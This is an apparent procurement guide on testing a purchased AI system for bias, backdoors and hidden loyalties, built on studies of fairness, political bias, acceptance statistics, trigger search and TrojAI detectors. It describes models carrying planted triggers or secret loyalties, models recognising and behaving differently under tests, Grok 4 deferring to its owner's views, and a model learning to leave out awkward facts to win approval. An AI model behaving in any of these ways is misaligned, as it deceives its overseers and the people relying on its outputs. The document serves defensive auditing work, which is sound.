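In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial tool that American health systems bought to find patients who needed extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The tool used one year's insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Cost seemed a sensible thing to predict because sicker patients usually cost more, insurers record costs carefully, and the extra help was partly meant to save money. Other companies, hospitals and government agencies built similar tools the same way.

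However, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poverty, difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The tool predicted these lower costs accurately, so it gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients.

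The team studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than White patients, who had 3.8. The tool did not use race as an input, so a contract that only banned the use of race would not have prevented the bias.

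In the best-known result, which comes from a simulation, correcting the disparity raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the two patients at the margin were equally sick. The simulation measures the size of the gap, but no actual product achieved that result. When the researchers trained new tools on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the tool was trained to predict cost, and 26.7% if it was trained to predict active chronic illness.

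The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with a combination of predicted cost and health cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758, with no change to the inputs or training process.

Obermeyer and colleagues could find the cause because they had the tool's inputs, scores and label, along with records of what later happened to the patients. Most outside researchers see only a product's answers. The team used a customer's data and contacted the manufacturer only after finishing the analysis, so a buyer may already have the evidence it needs to find a fault like this.

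A test for bias also has to compare the scores with the right outcome. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, so a test against cost would have found little wrong. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that he hoped developers would check their predictions for parity before a product reached a real patient. For this tool, that check would have had to compare the scores with how ill patients were.

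Human review barely helped. Doctors could consider enrolling patients with lower scores in the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who eventually enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random from each score band would have given 18.3%, and the gap between these figures could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9%.

A vendor could make a similar mistake with the agency's document system. If the vendor rewarded the model for summaries that analysts accepted without changes, the model might learn to write summaries that are easy to accept, even when they leave out awkward facts.

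### Missing cases and misleading clues

A vendor can choose the right label and still have too few examples of some groups. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. Of roughly 4,100 test images, 2,619 showed one skin type and 109 showed one of the darker types. The researchers considered 109 too few for a reliable judgement.

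Overall accuracy can hide poor results for such a small group. If the model were right 70% of the time on those 109 images and 90% on all other images, its overall accuracy would still be about 89.5%. A vendor can collect more examples once it knows which group is missing, so the agency should tell the vendor about unusual parts of its caseload, such as handwritten files from one regional office.

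More data will not necessarily fix a shortcut, which is a clue that works in the training data but has no reliable connection with the right answer. D'Amour and colleagues describe a 2019 study of a skin cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous, so the ink predicted cancer both in the training images and in test images from the same source. But a clinic using the model to help diagnose a lesion might not have marked it yet. Training on more marked photographs would only have strengthened the shortcut.

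Hospital records contain less obvious clues. Staff usually take routine blood samples in the morning, but they take extra samples at other times from patients they are watching closely. A model that predicts kidney injury could use the time of a test as a sign that a doctor was worried. It might then fail at a hospital with a different schedule.

In the agency's files, urgent cases might all have the same cover sheet, which would act much like a backdoor trigger that nobody planted. A tester can check for this by adding or removing the cover sheet and leaving the rest of the file unchanged, but only if someone already suspects the cover sheet.

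### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Even with a suitable label and good data, training can produce many different models. The equation x + y = 10 has many solutions and provides no basis for choosing one. Similarly, a training process is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on test cases from the same source as the training data. Those models may behave quite differently on cases from other sources.

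D'Amour and colleagues showed this by training models with the same data and code but different random seeds. A seed is a number that sets the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. They compared the models first on ordinary tests, then on stress tests of specific behaviours.

| Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers | Average accuracy 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points | Average accuracy 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points |
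| 100 language models that work out whom a pronoun refers to | Accuracy from 96.0% to 96.5% | Correlation between the model's gender associations and the real share of women in each job from 0.26 to 0.51 |
| 100 language models that score how similar two sentences are | Correlation with human scores from 0.87 to 0.90 | The same gender correlation from about 0.3 to 0.7 |

The models' scores on ordinary tests poorly predicted their results on stress tests. In one example, the researchers trained ten models to detect eye disease. Two of them behaved almost identically on images from the four types of camera used in training, but differently on images from a fifth type.

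The results for skin type were weaker. Performance on one type varied more between models than chance would easily explain, but the researchers called that analysis exploratory. The experiments are also old. They used language models with 340 million parameters, and developers now train models quite differently. The effect persisted in a larger image model, but these results do not show how much today's commercial models vary.

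D'Amour and colleagues conclude that the results of a stress test apply to the particular model tested and may not apply to others from the same process. Controls on data and staff can therefore make the process repeatable, but the models it produces may still behave differently. If the vendor retrains the agency's model with a new random seed, the agency should repeat its stress tests, even if the data are exactly the same.

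This variation can also help the vendor. Accuracy was only weakly related to gender stereotyping, so the vendor could tune several models, which is usually affordable, and deliver one that is accurate and relatively free of stereotypes. The seed used in pretraining also affected the stereotypes, but training several large base models is usually too expensive.

### Why "unbiased" needs a definition

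A vendor and a critic can examine the same results and disagree about whether a tool is biased. This happened with COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to receive a high-risk score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that defendants with high-risk scores reoffended at similar rates whatever their race.

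Both findings were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why they occur together. The relation between the two measures is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The symbols all refer to one group of people:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
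- FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk.
- FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the tool labels high-risk anyway.

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.7 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3 for each of two groups of 1,000 people. The groups differ only in how many people reoffend, which is 30% of the first and 50% of the second. By Northpointe's standard, the tool treats the two groups equally.

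| | 30% base rate | 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 300 | 500 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 210 | 350 |
| Others labelled high-risk | 90 | 150 |
| People who do not reoffend | 700 | 500 |
| False-positive rate | 90/700, about 13% | 150/500, or 30% |

People in the second group who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk as their counterparts in the first. An honest vendor with excellent data would face the same conflict whenever base rates differ and the tool makes mistakes. The vendor could equalise the false-positive rates by using a different threshold for each group, but then the positive predictive value or the false-negative rate would differ between the groups. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years.

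The base rates may be misleading. Official records cover only the crimes that authorities detect, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that the police watch some groups more closely than others. So recorded crime may be as poor a measure of actual crime as cost was of illness.

Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, so a formula cannot settle which measure to use. The right choice depends partly on what happens to the people a tool selects. False positives do serious harm if those people face a penalty, but if they receive medical help, the agency should worry more about sick people the tool misses. A contract that merely requires an "unbiased" system lets the vendor choose the measure on which its system does best. The agency should specify the groups, the outcome, the measure and the largest difference it will accept.

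### How much testing this takes

Measuring a modest difference takes many cases. Suppose the agency wants to know whether its system makes errors on 10% of files about one group and 12% of files about another. It wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if the groups have the same error rate. The standard approximation for the number of cases per group is

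n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88] / (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,800.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen false-alarm rate and chance of detection. At five minutes a file, checking 7,600 files would take over 630 hours. If one group appeared in only 3% of files, a random sample would have to include about 127,000 files to contain 3,800 files about that group. The agency can avoid such a large sample by selecting more of that group's files, but only if its records show which group each person belongs to.

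Testing one characteristic at a time can still miss serious unfairness. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example in which a tool selects every Black man and every White woman and nobody else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the results look like this:

| | Black | White | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
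| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An AI system can be unfair to people of a particular race and sex even when separate tests for race and sex find no difference. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. It can happen by accident, and they found similar, less extreme cases when they applied ordinary training methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a later study in which tools adjusted to be fair to each broad group often remained substantially unfair to combinations of groups.

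Each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of subgroups, so ten attributes divide people into 1,024. Checking 3,800 cases from each subgroup would take 3.9 million in total. Even if the system treated every subgroup identically, 1,024 tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 51 false alarms on average. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but require more cases.

Kearns and colleagues point out that an auditor needs less data if they only want to measure how much each subgroup contributes to unfairness in the whole population. The number of cases needed then grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes. But a subgroup with very few members can have a high error rate and still contribute little to that total.

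The main obstacle they studied is computation. A computer can easily check 1,024 subgroups, but 50 attributes would create more than a quadrillion, so the auditor needs a faster way to find the worst-treated subgroup than checking them one by one.

Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to a known problem called weak agnostic learning. "Agnostic" means that no rule has to fit the data perfectly, and "weak" means that a rule only slightly better than guessing is enough. An auditor could take the people who did not reoffend, note which of them the tool wrongly labelled high-risk, and look for a simple rule, such as "female, over 60 and disabled", that predicts these mistakes better than guessing does. Such a rule describes an unfairly treated subgroup. Conversely, a method that could always find unfairly treated subgroups could also solve the learning problem.

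Researchers believe that no efficient method can solve this problem in every case, even when the rules only combine attributes with "and". But real data are often easier than the worst case. Developers routinely use approximate methods such as logistic regression and boosting to solve learning problems that are intractable in theory. If one of these methods works for the learning problem on a particular dataset, auditors can also use it to audit the tool on that dataset.

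Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search for the subgroup that a tool treated worst, while a second algorithm adjusted the tool to treat that subgroup better. Their dataset covered communities and crime and had 18 protected attributes. The resulting tools had roughly equal false-positive rates across a large set of subgroups and were still reasonably accurate. An agency can run the same kind of search and check any suspicious subgroup on new cases, but the search can miss a badly treated subgroup.

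The agency also has to decide which subgroups count. No imperfect tool can be fair to every possible set of people, because someone can always pick out the people it got wrong and call them a subgroup. Kearns and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring auditors to define subgroups with simple rules about protected attributes.

### Measuring political bias

An evaluator testing a language model for political bias often has no correct answer to compare its output with. Developers have therefore tried to measure whether a model treats different political views alike.

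OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, each with five versions that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
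- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as its own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than its earlier models. The models showed little bias on neutral or slightly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones, with charged liberal questions having the strongest effect. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero, so a low score is hard to interpret without a comparison.

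OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed signs of political bias. That is reassuring for ordinary use, but most users rarely ask about politics. If only 1% of responses concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of the political ones showed bias. An agency that summarises political documents should therefore test the model on those documents.

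Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair made similar requests from opposing sides, such as a request to defend Democratic healthcare policy and one to defend Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. The scores for even-handedness were:

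| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

The test does not fully support ranking the models by the middle column. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness, and it tested GPT-5 without one. It also considered the top four models about equally even-handed.

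Both companies used their own models as graders and reported good results for their latest products. To check its grader, Anthropic compared it with GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of individual pairs. In a similar test, human raters agreed with each other 85% of the time. But two models could agree because they learned the same bias, so their agreement does not prove that either is accurate.

The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes approved a pair of answers when one was polite and neutral but avoided the request, while Claude marked the pair as uneven. An agency would have to decide whether an evasive answer counts as bias before it could use either score.

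In testing from outside the companies, CAISI found much more bias in Kimi K2 Thinking in Chinese than in English. OpenAI's early results suggested that the same kinds of bias appear across regions, but CAISI's finding shows that the amount can vary with language. OpenAI started with American English, and Anthropic mostly tested American political topics, so an agency can't learn much from either set of results about bias on other countries' politics.

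Critics such as Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, also object that new federal rules on neutral AI let vendors evaluate themselves. Hickok's advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, joined a coalition that told the White House budget office that Grok was "neither objective nor neutral". The coalition cited Grok's claims about "white genocide" and its use of Holocaust-denial talking points.

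That is compatible with a score of 96% if the two assessments measure different things. Anthropic's test compares how well a model handles opposing requests. A model could argue well for both parties and still repeat falsehoods about history. The test also used single questions, so it could miss bias that develops over a conversation. An agency needs separate checks for factual accuracy and for equal treatment.

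### Grok 4 and the problem of intent

A model could also get a balanced score while deferring to one person, as Grok 4 tended to do by consulting Elon Musk's views. A test that compares liberal and conservative requests might miss this, since Musk's views do not always match either side's. OpenAI's test leaves out behaviour that depends on web search, so it could miss a model that looks up its owner's opinions online.

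Outsiders could observe Grok 4's behaviour, but at least three explanations fit it. Someone at xAI could have instructed the model to follow Musk's views, or trained it by rewarding answers that agreed with him. The behaviour could also have arisen, as xAI said it did, because the model had information about who made it.

A published system prompt can help test the first explanation, if it is the one xAI used. Telling the other two apart requires the training data, the reward signals and the staff's communications, all of which xAI controls. Hickok reports that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, a document that describes a model's training, risks and tests. In a later model card, xAI acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail about what it had done to reduce it.

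The visible behaviour slightly favours xAI's explanation that it was an accident, because anyone who wanted to hide a loyalty to Musk would probably not have made the model look up his opinions where users could notice. But xAI had a strong interest in calling the behaviour an accident, and a badly planned attempt to hide such a loyalty could look the same.

Researchers' definitions of secret loyalty differ on whether unintended bias counts. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* requires intent. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model by whose interests its outputs advance and whether anyone disclosed this. As part of its case for studying the threat, the second paper mentions a deployed model that consulted one individual's views.

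A definition based on behaviour is more useful in a contract than one based on intent. The agency could prohibit the system from giving undisclosed weight to the views or interests of the vendor, its owners or anyone else. It could then reject a model that broke this rule without proving why it did so. Intent would still matter when the agency decided what to do next. If the behaviour was accidental, the agency might accept a corrected model from the same vendor. If someone had planted it, the agency would also need to investigate everything else that person could have changed.

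## Testing a finished model by its answers

A contract can ban a behaviour whatever its cause, but the agency then needs a way to check whether the model does it. Buyers usually rely on an acceptance test, run before they put a system to use. This is normally a black-box test, in which the testers see only the model's inputs and outputs.

The agency first chooses the inputs. To find everyday faults, it should draw a random sample of its own past case files, because these resemble the files analysts will upload later. The vendor should not see the sample in advance, or it could tune the model to do well on those files. For the same reason, a US government programme described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* tests models on data their developers have never seen.

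Next the agency decides what counts as a failure, such as a summary that leaves out a party to the case, and who or what will check for it. Finally it sets a pass mark, perhaps no failures in 10,000 files. At five minutes a summary, people would need more than 830 hours to check that many. The agency should settle all of this before it sees any results, because a failure is easy to explain away afterwards.

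Buyers have little settled guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests as "only beginning to emerge". In August 2026 NIST published a draft four-stage method that organisations can use to design tests for their own needs, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, leaves out adversarial testing and the interpretation of results, the parts that matter most for integrity.

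### What a clean result shows

Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of files like those in the sample. The chance that it gets through n randomly chosen files without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The agency can rule out any p that would make a clean result very unlikely, say less than 5%. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the agency can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. For 99% confidence, it would replace the 3 with 4.6.

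A rate of 0.03% could still mean 60 bad summaries a year in an office that processes 200,000 files. The agency can also reject a good model under this pass mark, because a model that fails on 0.01% of files, a third of the limit, has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000. If the agency allows one failure, it will reject fewer good models, but the upper limit for a model with one failure rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.047%.

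The rule is often used in medicine when a trial finds no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Thoroughness also matters when testing a model. If the agency's checkers notice only a fraction d of the failures, the limit becomes 3/(d × n), so checkers who miss half of the failures double the limit to 0.06%.

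Language models' answers also vary from one run to the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models each prompt 100 times. Even with the randomness setting at zero, about 5.5% of the answers were failures, and a single run per prompt would have missed many of them. In a similar experiment with 90 prompts, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that models with comparable benchmark scores could differ about tenfold in how many failures to expect in use.

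Running the same files repeatedly is no substitute for testing more files. If the agency runs 100 files 100 times each, it has 10,000 answers but only 100 independent draws from its caseload. The test could still miss a fault that affects one kind of file, even if the fault is present in as much as 3% of the caseload.

A clean record is harder to interpret when the system is an agent that can retry a task. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider dangerous tasks that an agent must complete in steps. Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four steps. If every failure in real use sends it back to the beginning, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that claim for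 only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that each step is no easier in real use than in the test, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test does not check this.

### When an attacker chooses the input

The rule of three makes a similar assumption, because it applies only to files drawn from the same population as the sample. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports that a system for turning plain English into engineering models succeeded in all 604 test cases. That puts the system's failure rate below about 0.5%, but the paper limits the claim to cases from the mixture it tested.

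A backdoor breaks this assumption. If the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one in a billion ordinary files, a test on 10,000 files has about a one in 100,000 chance of including it. The agency will almost certainly get a clean result and correctly conclude that the model fails on less than 0.03% of ordinary files. But the model will still fail on any file the attacker marks with the phrase.

Testers could try to find the trigger by guessing. If it consists of three arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are

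100,000³ = 10¹⁵

combinations. At 1,000 queries a second, trying them all would take 10¹² seconds, or about 32,000 years. A thousand times as much computing power would cut this to 32 years, but one more token in the trigger would multiply it by 100,000. At a hundredth of a cent per query, the three-token search would cost $100 billion. It would also fail if the trigger worked only in a certain kind of document, or if the testers didn't recognise the bad answer when they saw it.

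Real searches can do much better than this because many attackers will want a trigger that occurs naturally in the files they are targeting, such as a company's name or a date. At the same speed, testers can try a million names, dates and stock phrases in 17 minutes.

Testers may be able to find some triggers one token at a time. If each correct token slightly changed the model's answers, they could find the three tokens with at most 300,000 queries, which would take five minutes. A careful attacker will try to avoid such clues, and cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, some backdoors produce none for a tester who sees only the answers.

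A backdoor can also activate without its trigger. For comparison with their secret loyalties, Lamerton and Roger built a simple backdoor that made a model declare its love for a politician after a set phrase. At one stage the model did this for 21% of inputs without the phrase, and the final version did so for 1%. A tester who tried 300 inputs without the phrase on the final version would have a 95% chance of seeing the declaration at least once.

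Other methods start from a model's output and search for an input that triggers it. Neural Cleanse, a method for checking classifiers, looks for the smallest change that would push all inputs into a given category. If one category needs an unusually small change, someone may have planted a trigger for it. As *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains, this finds the trigger without a list of guesses, although such methods generally need access to the model's internals. They may also fail against a model with a broad secret loyalty, which would judge for itself when to act and so have no fixed trigger to find.

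For secret loyalties, testers can list suspects instead, because only a limited number of governments, companies and powerful individuals could plausibly have had a model trained to serve them. But each suspect takes longer to check than a possible trigger, because testers have to see how the model treats that suspect in many situations and tell favouritism from ordinary variation. With 200 suspects, 50 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, an auditor would need 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider searching even a moderately broad set of pairs this way too expensive. Still, 200,000 conversations is far fewer than 10¹⁵ queries, and an auditor could start with the most likely suspects.

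### How much an auditor has to know

Lamerton and Roger's audits of their secretly loyal models, which had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, show how much it helps to have a good guess about whom a model serves. They gave the auditor five levels of knowledge and at each level tried five techniques that use prewritten prompts. The simplest was to ask the model whom it served. Others involved writing the start of the model's answer, or of its private notes, and letting the model continue.

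| Level | What the auditor knew | Detection rate with prepared prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | The politician's name but not the condition | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique |
| 5 | Both the name and the condition | 18% for the 7-billion-parameter model |

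The 17% came from directly questioning the 7-billion-parameter model, which succeeded in five of 30 attempts. At level 5 the auditor already knows everything the audit is supposed to discover, so Lamerton and Roger treat that level as a way to confirm a suspicion.

The zero detection rates are imprecise because each combination of model, level and technique had only 30 answers. By the rule of three, no detections in 30 answers is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 10%. Each model gave 450 answers without a detection across the first three levels and all five techniques, which would put its average detection rate below about 0.7% if the answers were independent. They were not quite independent, because each prompt was used three times.

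Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model and adapts to its replies. At the first three levels, Petri's scores for the loyal models stayed close to those for the original models, and people who read the transcripts found no sign of the loyalty. At level 5, readers found loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three loyal models. But they also found it in 70% of conversations with the original version of the smallest model, apparently because that model went along with extreme requests even without loyalty training.

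An auditor therefore needs a baseline. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with the names of four other politicians, the politician the model was actually loyal to stood out on three of Petri's four scores. In the matching test with prepared prompts, the model showed loyalty to that politician 18% of the time and to the others 4% to 8%.

Reading the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each of several datasets and had a small commercial language model rate how worrying each one was, without telling it what to look for. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at about 3%, one of three was. These counts are small, but finding a single poisoned conversation is enough to start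 an investigation.

The agency can do this only if the vendor lets it see the data. Like a human inspector, the monitor can catch poisoned data only if it is fairly common and looks suspicious.

The audits covered three fairly small models from one family and one kind of loyalty. The loyalty was also inconsistent. It appeared less often in conversations run by Petri than in Lamerton and Roger's own test conversations, so the auditors may have failed partly because there was less to find. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with more resources could make the loyalty more reliable. That would make it more useful to the attacker, but perhaps also easier to trigger in an audit.

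### Where black-box tests work well

Black-box testing is still useful. If a fault affects 1% of ordinary files, testing 300 files gives a 95% chance of seeing it, even if no one knows its cause. Testing can also detect a consistent bias because it recurs, although measuring a small difference between groups can take thousands of cases.

Tests are most efficient when the agency has a specific suspicion, such as that the model favors one mining company. The agency can take 200 real files, make a copy of each with a rival's name in place of the company's, and have the model summarize both versions. People who don't know which company the agency suspects then compare the summaries. Suppose they find the model gentler on the suspected company in 12 pairs, gentler on the rival in two, and no difference in the rest. A model that treated the two companies alike would produce a split at least that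 lopsided only about 1.3% of the time. If the agency ran the same comparison for 200 companies, however, it should expect two or three results like this by chance and would need to repeat those tests on new files.

It is also useful to test inputs that are likely to cause failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that some combinations of model and question type produced no failures in 100,000 runs when the final answer was the majority vote of eight attempts. The failures that did occur were concentrated on particular inputs. After the agency finds one misread form, it will learn more from testing 50 similar forms than 50 random files, though it can no longer apply the rule of three to the results.

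An automated auditor can do this kind of follow-up thousands of times, trying an idea, reading the answer and changing its approach. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit to it. They then gave an investigator agent different tools for finding the behaviour. The most effective tools used other language models to write a wide variety of prompts. But the agent's success depended heavily on how the behaviour had been put into the model, so a good record on one set of test models does not show how well the agent would do against an unknown attacker.

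People still have to check an automated auditor's findings, because a model asked leading questions may claim a secret loyalty it doesn't have. When Lamerton and Roger reviewed 106 answers that their automated judge had flagged as evidence of a secret loyalty, they confirmed only 71.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model treats a test file like a real one, but current models can often tell the difference. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 language models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and the rest from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score estimates how often it would rate a test record as more test-like than a real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

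Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, so the results do not show that models consider the question unprompted. The scores also depend on the models answering honestly and on public records being a fair sample of real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that doesn't rely on asking the models. In all six models it examined, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to tell test prompts from real ones better than chance.

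The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites an Anthropic document reporting that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the tests. The evaluator had results but did not think they were good enough evidence of how the model would behave in use.

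Knecht and colleagues' finding is some comfort for a buyer worried about ordinary faults, but much less if someone has tampered with the model, because an attacker can make recognition of a test part of the trigger. Hua and colleagues showed that this was possible in 2025, when they trained a model to behave differently if it recognised a test.

A planted fault can escape testing even if the model doesn't always recognise a test. Suppose the fault would affect 1% of files, but the model behaves properly whenever it recognises a test file, which it does 90% of the time. Testers will then see the fault in only 0.1% of their files, and a test on 300 files will have a 26% chance of catching it. The chance would be 95% if the model never recognised a test.

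The agency can make its tests harder to recognise by sending real files through the software that analysts use, with the same instructions and no sign that anyone is marking the answers. This suits a general acceptance test, but searches for triggers and comparisons with swapped names are harder to disguise because they depend on artificial inputs. Li and colleagues recommend measuring how recognisable a test is and reporting this with the results.

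The agency can avoid the problem for everyday work by checking a random sample of live summaries after analysts have received them. The model cannot recognise these checks because the agency chooses which files to check only after the model has summarised them. But sampling finds a fault only after it has affected real work, and it will not reveal a trigger that nobody has used.

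## Searching a model's weights for hidden behaviour

A model's response to a backdoor's trigger is stored in its weights, even if nobody has ever used the trigger. An agency that holds the model's files can therefore search for the backdoor before an attacker activates it. This white-box inspection examines either the weights or the internal activity they produce when the model runs.

The largest trial of the approach was TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Reese and colleagues describe the results in the programme's final report. TrojAI assumed that the buyer, much like the agency, had a finished model that someone else had trained and could see little or none of the training data.

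### How TrojAI tested detectors

The programme's testers, led by the US standards institute NIST, trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors (which they called trojans) in about half of them. The models ranged in size from simple malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

Many of the image models read traffic signs. The testers added a coloured polygon to some training pictures to teach a model to mistake those signs for another kind. Some triggers worked only on one type of sign or in one part of the picture, while others tinted the whole image like a photo filter. In a simple computer game, the testers trained an agent to walk into lava when it saw a cross-shaped pattern of lava squares.

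The testers ran the programme in rounds, each covering one kind of task. They published some models, labelled to show which had backdoors, and research teams used these to build detectors. The teams then submitted their software, and NIST ran it on hidden models without an internet connection, so no one could examine a model by hand and help the detector. The detector estimated the probability that each model had a backdoor. In most rounds the testers also kept a third set of models to check whether teams had fitted their detectors to the hidden set through repeated submissions.

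The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. TrojAI first used a measure that penalised confident mistakes heavily, but replaced it because many detectors ranked the models well while giving unreliable probabilities. A high AUC means that a detector usually scores backdoored models above clean ones, but a buyer with only one model can't tell from it whether a score of 0.7 is a good reason to reject the product.

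### Weight analysis

Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights, sometimes in a way that is easy to understand. Suppose a model is trained to read any sign carrying a trigger as a speed-limit sign. In the model's last layer, each type of sign has its own row of weights, and the model outputs the type whose row responds most strongly. The speed-limit row must respond both to real speed-limit signs and to any other sign with the trigger, so it tends to develop unusually large positive weights. One team added up the weights in each row and used a standard statistical test to check whether one total was an outlier.

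Most backdoors are less obvious, so the teams usually had a classifier learn the signs from examples:

1. Collect models that are known to be clean or backdoored, and compute statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart using these statistics.
3. Compute the same statistics for the new model and let the classifier score it.

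One team used the weights directly. If T is the list of a model's weights, its detector estimated the probability of a backdoor as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·T + b)),

where training chooses the numbers w and b that best separate the known models. A model has far more weights than there were example models, so a formula that used all of them could separate the examples by luck. The team therefore kept only the 1,000 weights that separated the two groups best.

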